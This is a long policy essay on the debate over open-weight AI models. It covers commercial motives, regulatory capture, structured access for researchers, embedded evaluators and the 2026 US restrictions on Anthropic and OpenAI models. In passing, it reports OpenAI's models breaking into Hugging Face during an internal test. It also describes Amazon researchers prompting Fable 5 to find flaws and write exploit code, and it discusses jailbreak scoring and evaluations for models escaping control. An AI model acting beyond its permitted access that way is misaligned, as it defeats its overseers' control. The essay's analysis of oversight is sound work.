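The signatories argue that open weights increase competition among model developers and among companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. They add that customers want to keep control of their data and what they build around a model, without depending on a single provider. Both claims are largely right, though customers can still come to depend on a particular open model.

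Amodei accepts most of this. He agrees that open weights widen access and give customers more control, and that they strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He also rejects a ban on Chinese open models because the people he worries about are criminals, who would ignore it. He concedes that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but says "that has never been my goal".

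The two sides agree on part of the distillation question. The signatories defend training on another model's outputs as a common and useful technique. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, calls this defense the one surprising note in the letter. But the signatories also accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern and want targeted legal and commercial remedies. Amodei says he wants such remedies too. The two sides may still disagree about which efforts are unlawful, since neither text addresses whether merely breaking a developer's terms of service would count.

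### Safety after release

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Once a developer releases the weights, it can't control them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories still want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

These two positions are hard to reconcile. If a government waits until criminals have used a model to cause harm, it can stop the developer from publishing the next model but can't recall the first. The positions are consistent only if a laboratory test before release can count as a demonstration. In that case the signatories are close to Amodei, who wants to use tests to decide whether an open model is too risky.

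They also disagree about who gains more from access to a powerful model. According to the letter, attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and outsiders who can examine a model will find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't see, and a few of them would be "single points of failure".

Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. The letter's example is computer security, where a maintainer can sometimes repair a flaw within days. Both may be right about their own example, so a policy that suits models with hacking skills could be dangerous for models with biological ones.

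The signatories support their view with the history of open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) had already explained why that history may be a poor guide. When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, the maintainers can usually write and distribute a fix. Researchers often don't know how to fix a flaw in a model, and people who want to misuse the model won't install a fix.

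### What Anthropic would gain

Amodei's measures would help Anthropic commercially, whatever their merit. Chinese laboratories with fewer chips would build weaker models, which would put less pressure on Anthropic's prices. Action against distillation would protect Anthropic's lead directly.

Mandatory testing looks more neutral because it would also apply to Anthropic, but the same test result could restrict open developers more. Suppose tests find that an open model and a closed one both give dangerous help with biology. The closed model's developer can add a classifier that blocks such requests and still sell the model. The open model's developer can't rely on a classifier, because users would remove it, and so has to make the model itself less capable or keep the weights private.

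This difference in treatment would reflect a real difference in risk, so it isn't a reason to reject testing. But the rule would most burden the companies that publish very capable models, such as Moonshot and Meta, which are also the open developers that compete most closely with Anthropic. Amodei points to industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, including those of start-ups and universities. *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, acknowledges that Amodei opposes a ban but argues that testing and distillation rules could still severely restrict open models, letting Anthropic "pull up the ladder behind itself".

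Amodei's opposition to a ban is weak evidence against that charge. A ban would have removed cheap competitors, but he stated his position in answer to the accusation, when supporting a ban would have set Anthropic against nearly the whole industry. Refusing to sign the letter is slightly stronger evidence, because signing would have spared the company much criticism without obliging it to publish anything.

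### What the signatories would gain

Most of the signatories pay for AI models or sell other products that models lead customers to buy. They benefit when models are cheap, just as hotels benefit from cheap flights.

In the earlier example, a developer charged $10 per million tokens for a model that competing hosts would have sold for $2.50. A company using 100 billion tokens a month would pay $1 million at the first price and $250,000 at the second. If the lower price doubled use of the model, total spending on it would halve, but running it would take twice as many processors. The developer would lose revenue, while Nvidia could sell more chips.

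Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, lists signatories with each of these interests. Nvidia, AMD and Intel make chips. Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out servers where customers can run open models. Application companies such as Notion and Zendesk want to pay less for the models behind their products. Palantir has a more specific interest. AI Central reports that its chief executive, Alex Karp, said on 1 July that paying for AI by the token had "gone completely wrong", and that Palantir was expanding a partnership with Nvidia to build open-weight models for government agencies.

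The Little Tech Association was more candid about commercial interests in its letter to the White House, sent on behalf of 179 start-ups two days before the larger coalition's. According to AI Central, the association described access to foreign open models as a matter of commercial survival for companies that can't afford the leading closed ones.

The letter doesn't require anyone to release a model, and Google and OpenAI kept their best models closed after signing it. Their signatures may therefore go against their interests less than they seem to, even though both companies sell closed models. Nvidia's interests are mixed too, since it has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic and sells chips to both open and closed developers.

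| Proposal | Made by | Who would gain commercially |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on open weights | Both sides | Chip makers, cloud companies, application firms and open developers |
| Chip controls on China | Amodei | American developers, including Anthropic; chip makers would lose sales |
| Action against distillation | Amodei; the signatories where it is unlawful | Developers of the leading closed models |
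| Mandatory tests for capable models | Amodei | Closed developers, if they can pass by adding safeguards |
| More computing power for start-ups and researchers | The signatories | Start-ups, and the companies that sell them chips and servers |

On 3 September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, another of the first signatories, for about $12.9 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* reports that the site has over 3 million models and 18 million users. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting all model builders and would not require Nvidia's hardware, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026).

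Nvidia could keep this promise and still favour its own chips. Diario TI's *El control de Hugging Face* summarises an argument by Tobias Mann of The Register that Nvidia might give its products better documentation, more visibility or earlier support for new models. Anyone could still download the models, but they would be easiest to use on Nvidia's hardware.

Nvidia signed a letter that warned against leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers", but six weeks later it agreed to buy the main site for sharing open models. The US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report carried in Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* The inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the companies don't expect to complete the deal until the first half of 2027. Customers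 who escape dependence on a model's owner can still become dependent on the company that supplies the chips. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that American officials had earlier looked into whether Nvidia made it hard to switch to other suppliers.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained how sincere and self-interested people come to support the same rule. When he reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, he expected companies to welcome his attempts to remove expensive ones. Instead, some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed. He concluded that companies often want rules because rules can protect them from competition.

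His example is laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. Lee points out in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest alone might not have been enough to pass such a law. The Baptists supplied a moral reason that politicians could repeat in public.

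Critics of Anthropic see it as both bootlegger and Baptist, a company that argues for rules on moral grounds and would profit from them. The coalition behind the letter also fits the theory, even though it wants fewer rules. Nvidia and the cloud companies have money at stake, while Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the research group EleutherAI have long supported openness on principle and make the cause look less commercial.

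The theory explains why a rule attracts support but doesn't establish whether the rule is good. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his own theory "perhaps novel but crude".

Judging a proposal by what it leaves out can still help. Baptists who wanted people to drink less would also want the police to raid illegal stills, but bootleggers would not. If a coalition asks for Sunday closing laws but never mentions the stills, the bootleggers have probably had a say in its demands.

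Amodei's proposals partly pass this test, because mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic's own models. His three measures wouldn't limit how Anthropic uses those models for its own research. But a day later *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter he signed, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. The open-weights letter does worse on the test, because it acknowledges that releasing weights is risky but doesn't propose any duty for companies that do it.

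### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means shaping rules to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he thought an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". AI regulation is prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies have most of the resources, and regulators know less than the companies they regulate.

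Some advocates of open models accuse closed developers of exaggerating danger to get rules that open developers can't meet. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused others in the industry of attempting regulatory capture. He also called the benefits of open AI platforms "overwhelming". In a more detailed version of the charge, quoted by CSET, the computer scientist Andrew Ng said some large companies would prefer not to compete with open source, so their lobbyists were trying to persuade policymakers that AI is dangerous enough for large models to need a government licence.

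Accusing others of regulatory capture can also serve the accuser's interests. When LeCun made the accusation, Meta was giving away its Llama models and would have been one of the main companies affected by a licensing rule. A forum post, *Reverse regulatory capture*, uses its title as a name for complaining about capture in order to avoid regulation. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, includes one by LeCun in its list of apparently self-serving accusations.

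Wei and colleagues count a policy as capture only if industry influenced it and the result harms the public. A rule that helps Anthropic would therefore be capture only if it also made the public worse off. The definition also covers companies that lobby for weaker rules.

The researchers conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Most of the experts worried that industry would get weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of them said AI developers weren't trying to build moats through regulation because they hadn't yet turned their technology into a successful business. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost $1 billion.

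The first of these reasons is out of date, because Anthropic now has a large business to protect. The second still applies to developers who train a model from scratch, but much less to those who distil one cheaply. The study is therefore good evidence of what companies wanted in 2024 but weaker evidence of Anthropic's aims in 2026.

Some of the lobbying the interviewees described came from open-weight advocates. Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded Mistral, lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from certain requirements. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, promised to fund political candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy". Both companies were among the first to sign the July letter.

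Newer research also finds that companies more often resist rules than ask for them. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, 2026) studied 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025, including the negotiations over the AI Act. They found 249 cases that matched known patterns of corporate capture. Among the most common were companies' attempts to control the public narrative, especially by claiming that regulation stifles innovation. The July letter contains a version of this claim, that restrictions would "drive innovation overseas". But a claim can match a pattern and still be correct, and news articles about AI summits are not a representative sample of lobbying.

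Industry can also shape the evidence that governments see. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examines an earlier article that called for more evidence before regulation. Five of that article's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies, including Meta, Together AI, Databricks and Probabl. All four later signed the open-weights letter.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that companies overwhelm American regulators with technical evidence. It analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. After adjusting for comment length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study covers only written comments, and companies can also make their case in private meetings.

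### Divisions among safety researchers

People who worry about dangerous AI don't all defend restricted access, and those who do have different views of the profit in it.

The hopeful view is that the overlap makes caution easier to maintain, because withholding weights brings in money, while most precautions cost money and a company under pressure is tempted to drop them. Seger and colleagues want to create more overlaps between safety and profit. They suggest prizes of millions or even billions of dollars for breakthroughs in safety, so that safety research would be as profitable as making models more capable. They also suggest that the leading laboratories agree to spend a fixed share of their profits or research hours on safety, which would give each less reason to cut corners. Without such an agreement, a company can spend the revenue from a closed model on anything.

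Others fear that companies will abandon safety once it stops being profitable. A company has a commercial reason to keep its weights private, but none to slow down while its rivals catch up. In *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of AI development. Willison attributes their concern to intense competition combined with AI systems that speed up AI research. Five months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause.

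Seger and colleagues share some of this distrust, although they conclude that some models will be too dangerous to publish. They accept that laboratories restrict access out of concern about both competitors and misuse. They doubt that all developers will voluntarily adopt proper risk assessments, and want governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough. They also warn that a laboratory may choose a friendly auditor, or give researchers access because it expects them to support its market interests, in which case its controls can exclude critics as well as criminals.

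Some researchers want open weights partly because they need to inspect and change a model's weights to study how it works internally, which an ordinary API doesn't allow. Alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as people intend, often need to train a model further. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, and EleutherAI both signed the July letter. Fable 5's limits on AI research gave such groups another reason not to depend on a hosted model.

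Seger and colleagues thought in 2023 that publishing the largest models would help this research less than people hoped, because many outside researchers lacked the computing power to run them and the methods for studying a model's internals were not yet practical at that size. They suggested research APIs with deeper access. But the developer would still decide which parts of the model researchers could study, so it could influence their conclusions without interfering in their work.

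Advocates of openness also want to prevent a few companies from controlling a powerful technology. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended publishing an image model by saying that he trusted the community more than a "centralized, unelected entity". People who hold this view see concentrated power as itself a safety risk, so a restriction worries them more when it increases a company's profits.

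Seger and colleagues agree that open weights let more people develop AI and share in the profits, but argue that open weights do little to give the public a say in how AI is governed. A large developer can strengthen its position by publishing a model, because outsiders improve the model for free, the developer adds their best ideas to its products, and it can hire people who already know its tools.

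The two sides disagree partly about how dangerous current models are. Kapoor and colleagues object that some of the research used to justify restrictions did not measure the marginal risk of open models. The two sides also disagree about whether to distrust strangers who have the weights more than companies with no outside accountability. The 2023 forum post *To open source or to not open source* describes an early debate between one camp that pointed to the benefits and another that pointed to the risks. It praises the work of Seger and colleagues for considering both and looking for alternatives.

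Seger and colleagues add that a model may be too risky to publish only "at least initially", because society can build better defences over time. The restriction should then eventually end, but the overlap between safety and profit gives developers a reason to restrict a new model, not to release it later.

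## Who other than the seller could decide who gets access?

If a company profits from restricting access to its model, someone without that interest could decide who gets access. Shevlane himself described the objection that structured access centralises power in developers. They may be poor judges of who should get which capabilities, especially if they have something to sell, and they may not have to answer to anyone for their decisions.

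He replied that developers don't have to write the rules. Governments ban shops from selling alcohol to children, and the shops apply the ban. A government could likewise set standards for which capabilities developers may offer and to whom, and could require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access. Independent civil society bodies could also set such standards.

Shevlane also doubted that publishing weights would spread power. He drew on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between the freedom to do something and power over what others do. Publishing weights gives everyone only the freedom. If Anthropic published Mythos, a hospital could run it however it liked but couldn't stop a ransomware gang from running it too. The freedom may also be most useful to people who are already powerful. Buying handcuffs doesn't give someone the police's power to arrest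 people, and an employee can't put her boss under AI surveillance just because the software is available.

The distinction between freedom and power also counts against hosting as companies now practise it. Cursor had neither the freedom to run OpenAI's models without OpenAI's consent nor any power over OpenAI's rules. Shevlane accepted that the developer's power would spread only if structured access became part of a wider system of governance.

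### Ways to limit the seller's discretion

Six arrangements would each take some of the decision away from the seller or let outsiders check it.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What they can see | Abuse it would prevent | Abuse it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria with appeals | The seller, then an outside panel | The customer's case and the seller's reasons | Cutting off a rival on a pretext | Criteria written to suit the seller |
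| Independent access for researchers | A body that vets researchers | The model's internals and training details | Shutting out critics | Restricting ordinary customers for profit |
| Legal protection for good-faith testing | A court, if the seller acts against a tester | What any customer can see | Using contract terms to silence testers | Hiding whatever customers can't see |
| Embedded evaluators | The seller, but evaluators report publicly | Training, staff and internal documents, as far as the seller agrees | Exaggerating or hiding a danger | Ignoring the report |
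| Shared hosting body | The body | Customers' requests and usage records | Refusing access to competitors | Keeping the best models off the platform |
| Set conditions for releasing weights | An outside trustee | Results of agreed tests | Keeping a model closed after the danger has passed | Restricting newer models for profit |

Published criteria would have helped in the Cursor dispute. On appeal, OpenAI would have had to show a panel which terms it expected SpaceX to break and why. The panel could have ordered a stricter contract instead of a cutoff.

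The choice of criteria matters, though. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a way to score jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The first criterion is a version of marginal risk, and outsiders could check it by giving the same task to other models. But Anthropic is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also sell access to AI models. A small customer who loses access because of a high score might have chosen different criteria.

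Shevlane suggested the shared hosting body, which he called "GitHub for structured access" after the site where programmers share code. It would run models from many developers and employ experts to decide who may use which capabilities. He meant it for university laboratories and companies that can't afford their own infrastructure. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford their own, and would probably join only if the law required it. Holding several valuable models in one place would also attract thieves. The body would have to stay independent too, and Hugging Face, the closest equivalent for open models, agreed in September to sell itself to Nvidia.

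A company could set a simple condition for releasing a model's weights, such as promising to publish them once open models have matched the model on named tests for six months. If the company can rewrite the promise, as Anthropic rewrote its pledge to pause, outsiders have little reason to rely on it. Depositing the weights with a trustee would bind the company more firmly, but the trustee would need the right to delay publication if a new danger appeared.

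### What researchers need to see

Outsiders who want to check a seller's claims need more access to the model than customers get. To find out how much more, Bucknall and Trager reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). They sorted access into five categories: sampling (sending prompts and collecting answers), further training, inspecting the model's internals, changing those internals, and background information such as the training data.

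Sampling was enough for many tests of what a model can do, but often not for research into how it works. Limited access led researchers to drop some projects, including work on behavior that only the most capable models show. They also couldn't explain their results because they lacked information about a model's design or training.

Bucknall and Trager recommend a research API. It would show researchers which model they are using, how the developer trained it, and the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. It would also keep old versions available so that others can repeat an experiment, let researchers train the model further, and give access to related models that differ in size or training.

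Some of these features would also help competitors. A model's output probabilities reveal more about it than its answers alone, which makes distillation easier. Bucknall and Trager would therefore reserve the most sensitive access for trusted researchers with relevant projects. If the seller decides who qualifies, it can still turn away its critics, so a separate body would have to decide.

Shevlane describes a way to protect the seller's secrets. A researcher writes a program that analyses the model, and the seller runs it and returns the results. The researcher never sees the weights, but has to trust the seller to run the program on the right model and report all the results.

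Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send queries will miss too much. With access to the weights, an auditor can search for jailbreaks more effectively, study the model's internals and train it further. The paper also recommends access to documentation, data and the developer's own test results, and discusses secure facilities and contracts as ways to limit leaks.

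Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it as an attacker might. An outsider with an ordinary API account can't do the same to Mythos or Astra, so they can't check whether publishing either model would be as dangerous as its developer believes.

### Protection for testers

People who test a model for weaknesses without the seller's invitation often have to act like attackers and try to get past its refusals, so the seller may close their accounts or accuse them of breaking its terms. A legal protection would cover testers who report what they find and avoid harming anyone. It would need limits, perhaps on the number of requests, because otherwise a company collecting answers for distillation could claim to be doing research.

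When Fable 5 returned to the market in July, Anthropic invited security researchers to report jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports. Testers therefore have a recognised way to report problems, but Anthropic reviews the reports itself. It also has a strong reason to worry about what testers find, because a report by Amazon researchers had led the government to restrict the model in June. A graduate student with the same finding might keep quiet because they lack the protection that Amazon's size gives it.

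Employees who talk to outside testers may need protection too. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

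### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company and follows a model's development, instead of testing it shortly before release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for signs of deception, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model can do damage long before its public release. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Much of the risk also depends on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it was preparing to do this kind of work.

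In September 2026, Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, they and the heads of four other companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the accord commits them to working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which is a weaker promise than employee-level access.

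Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

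The nonprofit METR is a more independent choice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of partners but finds the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

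Anthropic says it can't publish everything evaluators see, because some of it would help malicious people and some, like details of its computing power, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator who sees both kinds of information could tell the public whether a particular secret is kept for safety or for commercial reasons. But the evaluators' announced work concerns the models' risks, such as signs that a model might escape control, so they have little reason to ask why a competitor lost its API access.

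Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims and report the results publicly. The proposal is meant for claims about loss of control, but evaluators could also check the claim that a model is too dangerous to publish, which would make some of the earlier tests of motive possible.

The evaluators' main weakness is that they depend on the companies. NPR describes a lopsided balance of power, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC who would pay for the work. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing report could lose its access, and even a very critical report doesn't oblige the company to act.

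### The June 2026 restrictions

A government can compel a company to act, as the US government did in June 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme in which developers would offer the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power against Anthropic.

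Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that from 12 June, Anthropic needed a licence to give any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. The rule also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

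The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day, after nearly three weeks offline.

According to Anthropic, the government acted because the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could also write the code. If that is right, the order prevented almost no harm, because anyone could have done the same with a downloaded model. But Anthropic did this testing itself, and the government hasn't published its evidence.

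Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but the classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models, staff to work with government evaluators, and computing power for the government's tests. The computing power could make the government dependent on a company it is supposed to check.

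According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners. They did not order it to do so. The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies.

Accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, whereas Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved it. Altman's statements support Axios' account. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (Kundu, 2026) reports that he told staff approval would be case by case. He also wrote publicly that he didn't like "the government picking the customers" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI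 defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*). The Commerce Department cleared a wide release by 8 July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*).

### Commercial or political discretion?

The restrictions overrode both companies' plans to sell widely, so profit can't explain why most customers had to wait. But OpenAI still had some commercial discretion, and limited the preview to partners and organisations that already had an OpenAI account representative, which a small start-up is unlikely to have. Although the government could reject customers OpenAI wanted, a customer OpenAI had no interest in had little chance of getting access. Kundu found it unclear what criteria the government applied.

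The government also brought political discretion into decisions about access. In March, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let Claude power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued, calling the label unlawful retaliation, according to News Ghana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* (2026). When the June controls ended, Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, which could cover much more than hacking (Fortune, 2026).

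The government's June order to Anthropic was not necessarily a punishment. Within two weeks the government had also restricted OpenAI, and a source told Axios that it did so because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. Officials may have feared both models for the same reason. Still, Anthropic got an order backed by penalties while OpenAI got a request, and outsiders can't tell whether the difference was justified without published criteria.

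The dispute with the Pentagon also shows how two of Shevlane's aims can conflict. He wanted governments to be able to set the rules, but he also hoped developers could use structured access to keep AI from governments that would use it for political repression. A developer can't reliably withhold its models from a government that decides whether the developer may sell them.

Hosting made the June order effective. A government can switch off a hosted model by writing to one company, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. One start-up founder told Dawn that the episode was "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative. Cutting off hosted models without warning may therefore push customers towards open models, which neither the government nor the developer can control.

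Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. That would also be a fair standard for Anthropic's decisions about its own customers. The executive order only partly meets this standard. It told officials to establish, by August, a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Secrecy may keep useful details from attackers, but it makes it hard for the public to check whether the government treats competing developers alike.
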